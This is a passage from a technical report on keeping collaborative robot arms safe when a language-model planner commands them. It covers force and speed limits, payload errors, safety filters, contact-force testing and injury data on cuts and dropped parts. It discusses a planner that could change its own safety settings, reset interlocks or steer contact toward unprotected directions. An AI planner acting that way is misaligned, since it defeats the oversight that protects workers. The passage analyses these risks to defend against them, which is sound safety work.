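DGUV writes that monitoring force also monitors pressure, provided that the integrator takes the shape of the edges into account. The threshold for a clamped hand would have to be 47.5 newtons for the 0.25-square-centimetre corner in the earlier example. This condition is hard to meet when a planner chooses what to pick up, because the safety controller cannot detect that the gripper now holds something with a sharper corner.

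### Stopping time and distance

A limit on stopping distance keeps the arm slow enough to stop within the set distance. Hartmann and colleagues write that if a robot lacks such functions, its manufacturer must measure stopping times and distances at 33, 66 and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach. The instruction handbook must also state the response time of each safety function. An integrator can therefore replace the 20 milliseconds assumed above with a response time for the actual arm, and should use the longest one given.

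If the robot stops and its brakes lock the joints while a hand is compressed, the squeeze continues at whatever force it had reached. DGUV therefore requires a means for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. The switch has to be within reach of someone with only one hand free, and it should work independently of the planner.

A planner may also command the same motion again after a stop. The safety functions in the 2025 edition include a restart interlock, which keeps a stopped robot from starting again until someone resets it. If the planner can send the reset, the interlock does not protect against repeated blows.

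### Speed caps in prompts and code

Developers can also tell the model in a prompt to stay below 0.1 metres per second near people, or add a few lines of code between the model and the arm to cap every requested speed at that value. Neither limit counts under DGUV's rule, which accepts only limits enforced by safety functions. The rule is written for measurements, but a risk assessment that relies on those measurements has to follow it too.

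A limit in the prompt is much weaker than one in code. A model can fail to follow an instruction or give more weight to a later one that contradicts it. The code applies the same check to every request, and a competent tester could verify it in an afternoon. But it still runs on an ordinary computer with no fault detection, and anyone who can update the planner can remove it, perhaps without realising what it was for. To count the cap as a safety function, the integrator would have to build the same comparison into the safety controller at performance level d.

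A cap in the code is still useful, even though it doesn't count as a safety function. The safety function stops the arm every time the planner commands more than the limit allows, and if a robot stops fifty times a shift, somebody will eventually want to raise the limit. A cap set slightly below the safety limit prevents most of those stops.

### Why the commands should not matter

The case for relying on these functions under a language-driven planner rests on four premises. The functions monitor what the arm actually does, whatever the planner requested. They work as reliably as the standard requires. Their settings keep even the worst reachable contact within the biomechanical limits. The planner cannot change those settings. If all four premises are true, no command can cause a contact above the limits, except in the rare event that a safety function fails.

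The safety functions measure motion most directly at the joints, where sensors read angles and speeds. They calculate the speed of the gripper's tip from those readings and the tool dimensions that somebody entered. To estimate contact force, the controller predicts the torque that the arm needs to move itself, its tool and its load, subtracts this from the measured torque, and treats the remainder as contact. Neither calculation uses the planner's description of its actions, so a wrong or hostile command cannot directly cause errors in the results, but wrong settings can.

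Reliability is the easiest premise to check, because manufacturers publish the figures. DGUV asks for performance level d and a category 3 structure, in which a single fault must not disable the function. The protection here depends on about four functions all working, so their failure rates add up. If each only just meets level d, one of them could fail dangerously about once in 29 years of continuous running. This risk is small compared with the others in this argument. However, the performance level does not cover worn parts that nobody replaces, and DGUV lists joint and brake wear as something that can change contact forces over time.

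It is hard to show that the settings cover the worst reachable contact. In a simulation by Benzi and colleagues, a speed limit alone was not enough. They used ISO's formula to calculate a limit of 0.37 metres per second for contact with a worker's shoulders. In one part of the motion, the arm reached the permitted kinetic energy of 2.5 joules at a lower speed, because of its posture and the movement of its other joints. A controller that checked only the speed limit would have let the energy rise further. Not all of that energy would have gone into a single contact, but the result supports using the whole moving mass when a planner may choose any posture.

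DGUV states that nobody should be able to deselect or change the safety limits in a way that creates a hazard. The standard's checksums help to detect tampering, but only if someone compares them with the recorded values. Part 1 also requires countermeasures against corrupted, delayed or disguised messages on the robot's internal network. These measures all assume that the planner is not among the people and programs allowed to make changes. But a planner that can operate a computer may be on the same machine as the configuration software, and perhaps a file that contains the password. The safest arrangement is to give the planner a connection that accepts only motion requests.

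The same failure can occur without the planner changing any setting. Some safety controllers hold two sets of limits, a lower one for when people are near and a higher one for when the area is empty. If the planner can switch between them, an integrator can rely only on the higher set.

### Wrong payload and tool settings

Even without an attack, an ordinary mistake in the payload setting can let the arm press harder than its force limit allows. Suppose the safety controller is set for an empty gripper, and the planner picks up a 5-kilogram casting. The casting pulls down with 49 newtons, which the controller registers as an outside force. When the gripper descends on a hand, the hand pushes up, and the first 49 newtons of that push cancel the casting's weight in the controller's force estimate. With a threshold of 140 newtons, the arm stops only when the force on the hand reaches 189 newtons.

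The opposite mistake is safer but annoying. If the controller is set for a 5-kilogram load and the gripper is empty, the missing weight registers as an upward push, and the arm stops at 91 newtons.

Incorrect tool dimensions cause a similar error in speed. If the wrist turns at one radian per second, the tip of a tool 10 centimetres long moves at 0.1 metres per second. If the planner has the robot pick up a rod that reaches 30 centimetres from the wrist, the end of the rod moves at 0.3 metres per second, but the safety function still calculates 0.1.

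A fixed program can largely avoid these errors because the integrator knows the weight and shape of every part in advance. DGUV expects users to adjust the safety limits for each new parts program while holding an enabling switch. A planner told to clear the bench might need different settings every few seconds. If the planner supplies the weights itself, it controls the settings used to supervise it, and if nobody supplies them, the settings are wrong for most of what it picks up. In their review of safety constraints, Zanella and colleagues name variable payloads as one reason even careful models of an arm's effective mass remain uncertain.

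One solution is to choose settings that work for the whole range of loads. With a payload setting of 2.5 kilograms, the error is at most about 25 newtons for any load from 0 to 5 kilograms. A threshold of 115 newtons then stops the arm before the force on a clamped hand exceeds 140 newtons, not counting the forces from accelerating the load. The integrator also has to calculate the speed for the heaviest load and the longest reach, and choose a gripper that cannot lift more than 5 kilograms. The arm will sometimes stop unnecessarily at 90 newtons, but this seems acceptable because nobody needs to change the setting during the shift.

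### Filters that adjust the speed

Fixed settings must always suit the worst case, which makes the robot slow. Researchers have built filters that instead adjust the permitted motion to the arm's posture, to an expected contact or to the nearest person. Such a filter sits between the planner and the motors, lets acceptable commands through and alters the rest, regardless of how the commands were generated.

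An energy tank gives the controller a fixed amount of energy, and every push that speeds the arm up draws on it. When the remaining energy reaches a floor, the filter scales the command down but keeps its direction. Benzi and colleagues filled their tank with 5 joules and set the floor at 3.4 joules while the worker's chest was the nearest part of the body, which left 1.6 joules of usable energy. When the shoulders became the nearest part, they lowered the floor to 2.5 joules, which raised the usable energy to 2.5 joules. Zanella and colleagues write in their review that a tank can also hold a learning controller to an energy limit while it is still learning, but they warn that many tanks are instead meant to keep the arm stable. A tank filled with far too much energy can keep the arm stable and still let every dangerous command through until the energy runs out.

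In the simulation, the tank let the arm move faster than ISO's speed limits for most of the way, which Benzi and colleagues take as evidence that those limits are too cautious. But much of the gain in speed may come from the tank's higher force limit. Their speed limit for the chest, 0.29 metres per second, comes from the clamping limit of 140 newtons, or about 0.39 joules in the spring model, while the tank's budget of 1.6 joules corresponds to the impact limit of 280 newtons. The tank also depends on correctly identifying the nearest part of the body. If it allows 2.5 joules for a shoulder and the arm traps a hand instead, the spring model gives a force of about 610 newtons.

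Control barrier functions reach a similar end by another route. The designer defines a margin h, for example the permitted kinetic energy minus the current kinetic energy, and the filter enforces this condition in every control cycle:

dh/dt ≥ −γ h

Here γ is a positive constant. The permitted rate of energy increase shrinks with the margin and reaches zero at the limit. If a command would break the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

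A limit on total energy also slows motion that doesn't threaten the person, such as backing away. Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026), in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, count only the energy of motion towards an expected contact. They tested both kinds of limit, set to 0.05 joules, on a Franka Emika Panda reaching forwards. The gripper reached 0.61 metres per second with neither limit, 0.14 with the limit on total energy and 0.56 with the directional limit.

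The extra speed comes with less protection, which matters a good deal when a planner gives the commands. The experimenters entered the direction of contact beforehand; the robot did not sense it. When they protected a direction at right angles to the motion, the filter hardly intervened, and the arm reached 0.57 metres per second. In the comparison above, the arm's total energy rose to 1.56 joules, about 31 times the directional budget. The filter would not have protected a person on the unprotected side, and an attacker who knew the protected direction could choose another. Zanella and colleagues recommend the total limit when nobody knows where contact will occur.

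Their contact test also provides little evidence about injury. The arm pressed against a soft object, and the estimated peak force was 13.4 newtons in the one trial without the directional filter and 10.3 newtons in the one trial with it. Both are far below any limit for the human body. A steady force of about 9 newtons remained in both trials, because a limit on energy before contact does not control how hard the motors push afterwards.

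SARA shield, the controller in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, uses the most information about the person. In each cycle, it takes one step of the requested motion, adds a complete braking manoeuvre, and works out everywhere the arm and each part of the person's body could reach in that time. If the arm could touch a part of the body, the arm's energy must be below the threshold for that part. If it isn't, the shield discards the step and carries out the last braking manoeuvre it approved. Since the arm starts from a standstill, it always has an approved way to stop, whatever command the planner sends next.

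The shield treats a contact as clamping unless it can rule that out, for example because the gap is wider than the body part or because the arm is moving away from the surface. It treats two hands lying one on top of the other as one thicker body part. The guarantee assumes that nobody moves towards the robot at more than 1.6 metres per second, but a hand that darts out to catch a falling part can be faster. The dimensions of body parts come from the 95th percentile, so someone has to tell the system when an unusually large person is working at the bench.

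Parma and colleagues apply a barrier function to distance instead of energy. Their filter predicts how close the person and the arm would come during an emergency stop, taking the person's acceleration into account, and keeps that distance above 25 centimetres. In a 15,000-second simulation, the robot completed 41 rounds of a pick-and-place task with a conventional distance monitor and 789 with their preferred version of the filter, which also let it reach 93% of the planned waypoints. Although the paper's title mentions compliance with ISO 10218, the filter implements only the standard's rules for speed and separation and does not limit the force of a collision if it fails to prevent one.

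The filter also came closer to failing than the paper's talk of a mathematical guarantee suggests. In a test with a real UR10e, the arm was at times still moving towards a person who was already inside the minimum distance, because it could not reverse quickly enough. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing the minimum distance. The filter ran in Python on a desktop computer and missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles per second. When this happens, the arm repeats its previous command. That is probably harmless in most cases, but a safety function needs stronger evidence.

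| Design | What it limits | What it has to know about people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed safety functions | Speed, position, force, stopping | Nothing | Commercial arms, built to a performance level |
| Energy tank (Benzi and colleagues) | Total kinetic energy | Nearest part of the body | Simulation |
| Barrier on total energy | Total kinetic energy | Nothing | Real arm, research software |
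| Barrier on directional energy (Zanella and colleagues) | Energy towards one expected contact | Direction of the contact | Real arm, research software |
| SARA shield | Energy at each possible contact | Positions of all body parts | Research software with motion tracking |
| Barrier on distance (Parma and colleagues) | Predicted distance | Positions, speeds and accelerations | Simulation and real arm, research software |

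Under DGUV's rule, an integrator cannot count any of the research filters in its current form as a safety function. Running a filter on top of a fixed safety function does not let the arm move faster unless the integrator also raises the fixed limit. If that limit is 0.10 metres per second, the arm never exceeds it, whatever speed the filter would allow. If the integrator raises the limit, the higher value determines how bad a contact can be when the filter fails. With a fixed limit of 0.45 metres per second throughout the workspace, the spring model gives about 480 newtons on a clamped hand.

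To use the extra speed, the whole chain, from the sensors to the filter, has to meet the required performance level. Parts of it may be able to do so. Parma and colleagues write that manufacturers have begun to sell certified systems for tracking people, following a 2022 international specification for vision-based protective devices. Many of the small companies that buy these arms prefer something simpler and cheaper, according to the review by Zanella and colleagues, so the slow fixed limit still applies to them.

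## Measuring contact forces when the robot's program can change

An integrator can use the spring model to choose a speed to start from, but ISO 10218-2:2025 requires proof from measurements on the finished application. The robot hits a device that compresses roughly as a hand or a chest would, and the integrator compares the recorded force and pressure with the biomechanical limits.

### From a list of contacts to a reading

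COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021), a protocol from an EU-funded project on robot safety, describes how to test clamping contacts. The integrator lists the contacts found in the risk assessment, with one row for each combination of tool, workpiece, posture, speed, direction and body part. If the program switches between sets of safety limits, each set needs its own rows. For the technician's bench, one row might be the gripper lowering a housing at 0.10 metres per second onto the back of a hand beside the fixture.

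COVR advises that vandalism does not usually count as foreseeable misuse. This is reasonable for a fixed program, which a vandal would have to rewrite. With a language-driven planner, a list of contacts that excludes vandalism may omit the ones an attacker would choose.

In the measuring device, a plate slides on guides and presses on a spring with a force sensor behind it. A soft layer on the plate imitates skin and flesh. DGUV specifies springs with the same stiffnesses as in the speed calculations, such as 75 newtons per millimetre for the hand and 25 for the chest. The soft layer is 7 millimetres thick and fairly hard for the hand, and 21 millimetres thick and very soft for the abdomen.

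If the robot cannot reach the head or neck, DGUV lets the integrator use the hand's 75 N/mm spring for every body region, because in its experience changing the spring made little difference to the force. The spring model predicts a larger difference, with 1.7 times as much force on the hand's spring as on the chest's. The stiffer spring is the cautious choice in either case.

The device needs a rigid support, because a support that bends absorbs part of the impact and makes the measured force too low. COVR specifies a support at least 20 times as stiff as the stiffest spring. For the hand, that means at least 1,500 newtons per millimetre, so at 280 newtons the support bends by less than 0.2 millimetres while the spring shortens by 3.7 millimetres. The device must also face the oncoming robot squarely.

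The integrator lets the robot warm up for an hour with its final tools, workpieces, program and safety settings, and switches off any feature that softens contact but is not a safety function. The robot then carries out each item on the list three times.

DGUV asks for at least 1,000 force readings per second and a low-pass filter at 100 hertz, since contact signals normally contain no higher frequencies. With the example robot and a clamped hand, the device takes about 22 readings before the force peaks, and the filter hardly changes the peak. Testers compare the peak with the impact limit and the force remaining after half a second with the clamping limit.

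The two readings can differ greatly between robots. When Svarny and colleagues drove two arms down onto such a device, the UR10e sprang back and left no lasting force, while a KUKA LBR iiwa stayed in contact and oscillated. They concluded that the 280-newton limit could apply to the UR10e and the 140-newton limit to the KUKA. But under DGUV's rule, an integrator can rely on the rebound only if it is a safety function.

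Free impacts are harder to reproduce because a device bolted to a frame cannot recoil. The spring model allows the example robot to hit a free hand at 1.35 metres per second. At that speed, a fixed device would measure about 1,430 newtons instead of 280. The error is much smaller for the chest, which is heavier.

### Recording pressure

To measure pressure, the integrator lays a film over the soft layer. The film stains where the robot presses on it, and software converts the stain into a map of peak pressure. COVR recommends the most sensitive film that the contact will not saturate. A thin sheet of PTFE (the plastic in non-stick pans) protects the film, and a microfibre cloth keeps rough surfaces from creating tiny spots of very high pressure. Humidity and temperature also affect the reading.

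The film records only the highest pressure at each point, so it cannot show whether that pressure came from the initial blow or from the squeeze that followed. The safe course is to compare it with the lower limit, which is the one for clamping. D'Antona, Farsoni and colleagues (2025), in *A Variable Stiffness System for Impact Analysis in Collaborative Robotics Applications*, avoided this problem by building a device that records pressure over time with a 32-by-32 grid of sensors. They also cite a comparison on artificial knee joints in which an electronic sensor gave values 11 to 36% higher than film. If film also reads low in robot tests, a contact that narrowly passes may be over the limit.

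### What Annex N and ISO/PAS 5672 add

ISO/TS 15066 left most of these details open. Annex N of ISO 10218-2:2025 describes how to measure contacts and calibrate the measuring devices. It is based on a 2018 American technical report that, according to ANSI, includes guidance on when an application needs testing.

A separate document, ISO's *Robotics* (2023), or ISO/PAS 5672, covers the same topic in more detail. It describes two ways to measure free impacts, using either a device whose measuring unit can move or a fixed device whose readings the integrator converts. It also covers spaces too cramped for the device and includes designs for rigid supports, report templates, and worked examples for a pick-and-place robot and a mobile picker. It excludes friction and shearing, and does not explain how to identify hazardous contacts. An integrator whose robot has a planner can therefore use it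 to measure the listed contacts better, but not to decide which contacts belong on the list.

### How closely the devices imitate a body

*Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) reports that the spring values in ISO/TS 15066 came from a literature review and that nobody had checked them on people. Behrens and Zimmermann, working for Fraunhofer IFF and for IFA, DGUV's research institute, used recordings from the Fraunhofer volunteer experiments to find better values. For each point on the body, they plotted the force against how far the tissue compressed. The curve starts almost flat and then rises in a nearly straight line, whose slope gives the stiffness of the spring.

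The curves come only from impacts with the semi-sharp plunger. Behrens and Zimmermann could not use the blunt impacts because the foam disc itself compressed, and they left out the slow clamping tests, which gave flatter curves. A device built to these curves may therefore be too stiff for slow clamping, which would make its readings somewhat too high.

Behrens and Zimmermann warn that testing robots against the new Fraunhofer limits with the old springs would give wrong results and could endanger workers. An integrator who adopts the stricter limits for the trunk and thigh therefore also needs springs that match them. *Development of Biomechanical Response Curves for the Calibration of Biofidelic Measuring Devices* (2024) later presented response curves as a basis for calibrating the measuring devices.

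Devices of the same design can give different readings. In *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*, Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022) hit three commercial devices with a pendulum at 0.5 and 1 joule. The peak forces differed by about 5% on average and by up to 10%. In faster tests with a motor, a device with 1.5 kilograms of moving parts overshot by 10 to 25%. That error makes the robot seem more dangerous than it is, so the robot runs slower than it needs to, but no one is put at risk. A device that reads low is a greater concern, and an integrator can allow for it by keeping readings at least 10% below the limits.

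### Five ways to assess the same contact

Kirschner and colleagues tested their competing interpretations of ISO/TS 15066 in practice, using the ambiguous case of an arm that hits a trapped hand and springs back at once. An integrator could calculate the permitted speed from the impact limit of 280 newtons, using the hand's own mass, an immovable hand, or an immovable hand and the robot's posture-dependent mass. The integrator could instead find the speed by measurement, with either 140 or 280 newtons as the limit.

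They measured the force at the centre of each arm's standard test area and at a point 10 to 20 centimetres further from the base. The table gives the results for speeds calculated by assuming the hand could not move. Those speeds should have kept the force at or below 280 newtons.

| Arm | Speed (m/s) | Force at the centre (N) | Force further out (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots UR10e | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
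| Franka Emika | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5-700 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

All four arms exceeded the limit at the centre. The Techman arm's result was the most surprising, because Kirschner and colleagues had only its total mass and expected the formula to overestimate the force. For the Franka arm, the more precise mass led to a higher speed and forces of 413 and 347 newtons. The team concluded that integrators should not use the formula for this kind of hand contact.

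Their conclusion about the back is less convincing. They write that the formula mostly overestimates the force there and slows robots unnecessarily, since the readings were well below the 420-newton limit. But their table lists the same speeds for an immovable back as for the hand. At those speeds the formula predicts about 175 newtons, and seven of the eight readings were higher. If the listed speeds are correct, the formula underestimated the force on the back as well.

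Measurement avoids these errors, but laboratories may carry out the test differently. Scibilia, Valori and colleagues (2021) compared results between laboratories in *Analysis of Interlaboratory Safety Related Tests* because the exact procedure was still unclear to integrators who wanted to test their own robots.

### Collision-force maps

A collision-force map shows how hard a particular robot hits at different places and speeds. Svarny and colleagues made 934 measurements with the UR10e and the KUKA arm, with the robot always moving down onto a device set up to mimic the back of a hand. At the same speed, the force varied by more than 100% across the workspace.

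They then fitted a formula for each robot. For the UR10e, with the speed v in metres per second and the distance d from the base and height h above it in metres, it is:

ln F = 6.299 + 3.376v − 1.105d − 1.307d² − 1.526dh − 6.695h² + 4.092d²v − 6.009dv² + 8.521dh²

At 0.20 metres per second, the formula gives about 400 newtons close to the base and low down (d = 0.52, h = 0.14), but about 140 newtons far out and high up (d = 0.89, h = 0.46). ISO's formula, with an assumed mass of 15 kilograms, gives 212 newtons in both places. An integrator who relied on ISO's formula would underestimate the force near the base by almost half.

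Svarny and colleagues fitted the map using 27 combinations of position and speed. Across all the measurements, it underestimated the force by at most 3.7% for the UR10e and 9.3% for the KUKA arm. They suggest adding 10% to every prediction. They conclude that, before adding that margin, the UR10e could move at 0.16 metres per second under the 140-newton limit, or 0.36 under the 280-newton limit, at a point 0.8 metres from the base and 0.4 metres above it.

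The lower of these speeds is an extrapolation, because the slowest test ran at 0.20 metres per second. The formula should not be trusted far below that speed, since near the base it gives 184 newtons even at a speed of zero, when the robot would not hit anything. Svarny and colleagues also do not expect their results to hold for other robots, or for other directions, arm configurations or points of contact on the same robot. Lowering the torque limit, a safety setting, reduced the KUKA arm's forces by about 5% on average.

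Kirschner and colleagues propose a simpler map of measured forces by speed and body region at two positions. An integrator saves several trials by using the map to pick a promising speed and then confirming that speed by measurement.

### When every instruction changes the program

DGUV accepts measurements of a few selected contacts if the application and its paths are well planned, but it calls for new measurements after a change to the program. COVR is stricter and requires a new validation after any modification. It also recommends locking the controller so that only authorised people can change the program.

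Kirschner and colleagues found that preparing to measure one contact took about half an hour and finding the fastest permissible speed took around six trials, for a total of about 0.87 hours per contact. Measuring three contact points for each of two body regions came to 5.22 hours, excluding pressure measurements. They concluded that repeating this after every change makes flexible workplaces uneconomical, and they were considering robots that people reprogram occasionally. A planner that composes a new motion every minute would produce 480 in an eight-hour shift, and measuring one contact for each would take about 418 hours.

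The integrator therefore has to measure something that stays the same when the instructions change. It could be the safety settings, a set of permitted motions, or the relationship between the robot's motion and its force.

### Measuring the worst cases

The integrator can measure the worst reachable contact, which does not change when the planner receives a new instruction.

For the 15-kilogram robot with the two speed zones calculated earlier (0.10 metres per second near the bench and 0.45 above, with heads out of reach), a measurement plan might look like this:

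| Contact | What to vary | Rows | Force predicted by the spring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand clamped on the bench, 0.10 m/s | Three distances from the base, two postures, gripper empty or holding 5 kg | 12 | Up to 137 N |
| Free chest, 0.45 m/s | Two distances, two postures, 5 kg load | 4 | Up to 356 N on a fixed device, equivalent to 279 N on a free chest |
| Hand clamped under the sharpest permitted object, 0.10 m/s | Three distances, with the worst posture and load from the first row | 3 | Up to 137 N, with pressure film |

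Measuring the 19 rows at 0.87 hours each takes at least 16.5 hours, or about two working days. The test program should command more than the permitted speed, so that each reading includes the overshoot before the safety function stops the arm. With a 10% allowance for the measuring device, a clamped-hand test passes if the peak force is no more than 252 newtons and the lasting force is no more than 126 newtons. The pressure recorded on the film must also be no more than 171 newtons per square centimetre, the clamping limit for the back of the hand less 10%.

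The rows closest to the base are the most likely to fail. DGUV's remedy is to lower the force and speed limits first, and to change the design if the pressure is still too high, for example by adding padding. The integrator could also set a position limit that keeps the arm out of the area near its base, which might allow the higher speed everywhere else.

The main drawback of this approach is that the robot has to make every move slowly. Nobody can be certain that the plan includes the worst posture or object either, so the integrator should measure a few unplanned positions from time to time. Any reading above the recorded maximum means the plan left out a worse case. Log entries of the gripper holding objects heavier or sharper than those tested are another warning sign.

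### A library of measured motions

The integrator can instead restrict the planner to motions that have already passed a measurement. The planner chooses which motion to run and when, but cannot alter it. Each motion can then have its own speed limit, so the low limit for motions that could clamp a hand near the robot's base does not have to apply to all of them. In DGUV's example measurements, lightweight robots could move at up to 0.4 metres per second where only blunt contact with a hand or arm was possible.

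Suppose the example robot needs 20 motions for its work at the bench, and each has two contacts worth measuring, such as a hand under the gripper and a forearm beside the path. Measuring all 40 contacts takes 34.8 hours, and each further motion adds 1.7 hours. The paths from one motion to the next may also need measuring, and 20 motions can follow one another in 380 different pairs. If every motion starts and ends in the same resting posture, there are no extra paths to measure.

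A motion that takes a target position from the planner can be carried out in many ways, so the integrator has to measure it at the limits of the permitted area, with the heaviest load and the sharpest part. If the planner may also choose the speed or the angle of approach, the number of rows soon approaches or exceeds that of the worst-case plan.

The restriction also has to hold when the planner or its computer fails. If only ordinary software enforces it, the integrator still has to measure the worst case. One solution is to store the motions in the locked controller and have its safety functions check that each one stays within its speed and position limits.

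This approach usually fails gradually. Staff ask for motions the library lacks and someone adds one without measuring its contact forces, or someone widens a target area to reach a new shelf. An integrator can catch this by comparing the motions in the controller with the measurement records. A rise in refused requests is an earlier sign, because it means the library no longer fits the work and people will be tempted to work around it.

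### Predicting the force

A validated model could check each new motion before the robot carries it out and lower the speed wherever the predicted force is too high. This would leave the planner the most freedom. A collision-force map is the obvious candidate for this model because it already includes the effects of the motors and the robot's reaction to contact.

For the example robot, the integrator could measure nine positions at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 metres per second, the range that matters for a clamped hand. By Kirschner and colleagues' timings, setting up the device nine times takes 4.5 hours, and measuring three blows at each of the 27 combinations of position and speed takes another 1.9. These measurements produce one map, which covers only one direction and one load. Covering three directions, each with an empty gripper and with a 5-kilogram load, requires six maps and about 38 hours.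 The integrator then needs to measure at other positions to find out how large the maps' errors are.

Even six maps leave out most of what a planner can vary, including the elbow's posture, the part of the robot that hits the person and the shape of the object in the gripper. They also predict force but not pressure. Like the research filters, the prediction software would have to become a safety function before its predictions could be used to justify a higher speed.

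The clearest sign that the model is failing is a check measurement more than 10% above its prediction, which uses up the margin that Svarny and colleagues suggest. The integrator should also count how often the planner requests a motion outside the measured range. No measurements support the model's predictions for such motions, so the robot has to reject them or run them at the worst-case speed.

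For an open-ended planner, worst-case measurement is the soundest of the three approaches because it does not depend on recognising what the planner is about to do. A library suits work that repeats often enough to justify the measurements. A force map is not yet good enough to approve motions by itself, but it can improve the worst-case plan by showing the integrator where in the workspace the robot hits hardest, and so where to put the measuring device.

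## Contact injuries that the limits do not prevent

A robot can pass every test in the measurement plan and still cut someone, crush their finger or knock them over. The biomechanical limits apply to one brief contact between a fairly blunt surface and a healthy adult who stays standing. A fixed program mostly keeps to those conditions because an integrator arranged the work that way, but a language-driven planner can violate those conditions with an ordinary command while the arm stays within its speed and force limits.

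### Edges, points and carried objects

At 0.25 metres per second, the spring model gives a force of 265 newtons on a hand clamped under the example robot. Over 1 square centimetre, that is a pressure of 265 newtons per square centimetre, below the impact limit of 380 for the back of the hand. If the same arm motion applies that force over 0.3 square centimetres, roughly the area of the end of a 6-millimetre dowel, the pressure is about 880 newtons per square centimetre, more than twice the limit.

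A screwdriver tip of 1 square millimetre reaches the clamping limit of 190 newtons per square centimetre at a force of 1.9 newtons, which is too small for the arm's force monitoring to detect reliably. By the spring model, the arm would have to move at less than 2 millimetres per second to stay within the limit, and at that speed the 70-centimetre move across the bench would take six and a half minutes.

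Such calculations also apply the pressure limits beyond the evidence for them, which came from a plunger with a face of almost 2 square centimetres. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of edges by dropping weights of 0.5 to 8 kilograms onto pig dew claws and chicken drumsticks, which stood in for clamped human fingers. The weights carried one of three aluminium shapes with unrounded edges: a wedge, a pointed corner or a sheet 1.5 millimetres thick.

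The corner cut chicken skin at an average of 78 newtons and pig skin at an average of 496, though the pig skin results varied very widely. Human skin on the back of the hand is about 2.3 millimetres thick, which is thicker than the chicken skin and within the pig skin's range of 1 to 6 millimetres. Slaughterhouses also heat-treat pig skin, which toughens it. The force needed to cut human skin may therefore lie between the two averages. If it is near 78 newtons, a corner can cut a finger at little more than half the clamping force limit of 140 newtons.

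Kirschner and colleagues concluded that clamped impacts with edged objects can avoid open injuries at speeds below 0.5 metres per second. They checked this with a real arm that pressed a screwdriver and a circuit board against pig dew claws at 0.1 and 0.2 metres per second, and found only imprints in the skin. But they had chosen a posture that reduced the arm's effective mass to less than 2 kilograms. The example robot's effective mass is 15 kilograms, and at 0.1 metres per second it carries ten times the energy of their screwdriver test. In their next paper, the team also described the drop tests less favourably, writing that speeds from 0.25 metres per second upwards easily cut the skin.

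*Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers hands that can recoil. One pendulum carried a pig's foot or dew claw, and a second pendulum struck it with the same three shapes at effective masses of 3 to 9 kilograms. The table gives the percentage of impacts that cut the skin, first with 2.6 kilograms behind the hand (a hand and forearm) and then with 6.4 kilograms (a whole arm).

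| Shape | Up to 0.5 m/s | Up to 1 m/s | Up to 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 0 / 0 | 0 / 8.3 | 19.8 / 31.8 |
| Corner | 0 / 16.7 | 25.0 / 31.7 | 54.2 / 62.7 |
| Sheet | 0 / 0 | 6.3 / 6.3 | 40.6 / 39.6 |

A hand that is free to recoil is much harder to injure. Injuring one took more than twice the mass and speed needed to injure a clamped hand. But under the spring model, the example robot is allowed to hit a free hand at up to 1.35 metres per second if the surface is blunt, and a corner moving at such speeds often cuts the hand.

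Many real contacts are glancing. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) carried out 1,080 impacts in which the shape slid along the skin. At 70 degrees to the surface, 19% of impacts caused a cut, an abrasion or a tendon injury, compared with 11% at 45 degrees. The skin stayed intact up to 0.78 joules with the corner, 1.10 with the sheet and 2.68 with the wedge. Head-on impacts caused injury at less than half the energy, so an integrator should design for head-on impacts.

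As it crosses the bench at 0.45 metres per second, the example robot carries about 1.5 joules, twice the threshold for the corner. Even that threshold may be too high, because the gentlest corner impact in the experiment was about 0.7 joules and the tests could hardly have found a lower threshold. Kirschner and colleagues call for tests at lower energies. They also assume that people tolerate no more than pigs do.

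*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments in which the German Aerospace Center used a lightweight robot arm to drive a screwdriver, a knife and a needle into soft material such as lamb tissue. With collision detection off, the tools penetrated deeply. Even with detection on, a knife that slides in easily may not produce enough force to trigger a stop.

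A robot can also injure someone by dropping an object. Limits on the arm's speed and force do not apply to the fall, because gravity accelerates the object. If the planner opens the gripper 30 centimetres above the bench, a 5-kilogram casting lands with almost 15 joules of energy. The spring model gives a peak force of about 1,500 newtons on a hand lying flat, more than five times the impact limit. A part dropped onto the hand from that height would have to weigh less than about 180 grams to stay within the limit.

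### Restricting what the planner can pick up

The integrator therefore has to restrict which tools and objects the robot handles, as well as how it moves. DGUV already considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for power and force limiting (PFL). If the program is fixed, the integrator can exclude them once, at the design stage, but if a language model plans the task, the exclusion also has to cover hazardous objects that turn up later, such as a craft knife left on the bench.

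An integrator can tell the planner to refuse sharp objects, but physical restrictions are more dependable. A feeder can present only approved parts, and a gripper can have jaws shaped to fit those parts and little else. The integrator can leave out the tool changer or have the safety controller lock it. A spring-loaded sleeve can cover a screwdriver bit until the bit presses on a screw. To prevent drops, the safety controller can stop the gripper from opening unless it is just above a surface, and the gripper should keep its grip if the power fails.

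Some jobs need sharp-edged parts. For circuit boards, Kirschner and colleagues suggest using space limits and barriers to prevent clamping, then choosing a speed from the data on unclamped hands. This could work with a planner if the safety functions enforce both the space limits and the speed, and if the planner cannot create new clamping points. The arm could still crack a plastic housing and keep working with a jagged edge that no risk assessment covered.

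### Head, eyes and throat

The limits for the head apply to blunt loads on the skull or face. A load that a forehead tolerates could blind an eye or close an airway, so DGUV forbids any contact with the eyes or larynx. It also calls for a system layout that prevents contact with the rest of the head, even under foreseeable misuse. Where the layout cannot prevent all such contacts, the integrator must minimize them and measure those that remain.

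For a fixed program, a low bench and a low path may be enough to keep the arm away from a worker's head. A language model planner, however, can raise the arm at any time. An arm with a reach of 1.3 metres on a bench 0.9 metres high can get to 2.2 metres, which is above the head of almost any worker. The layout then protects the head only if the safety controller limits where the arm can move.

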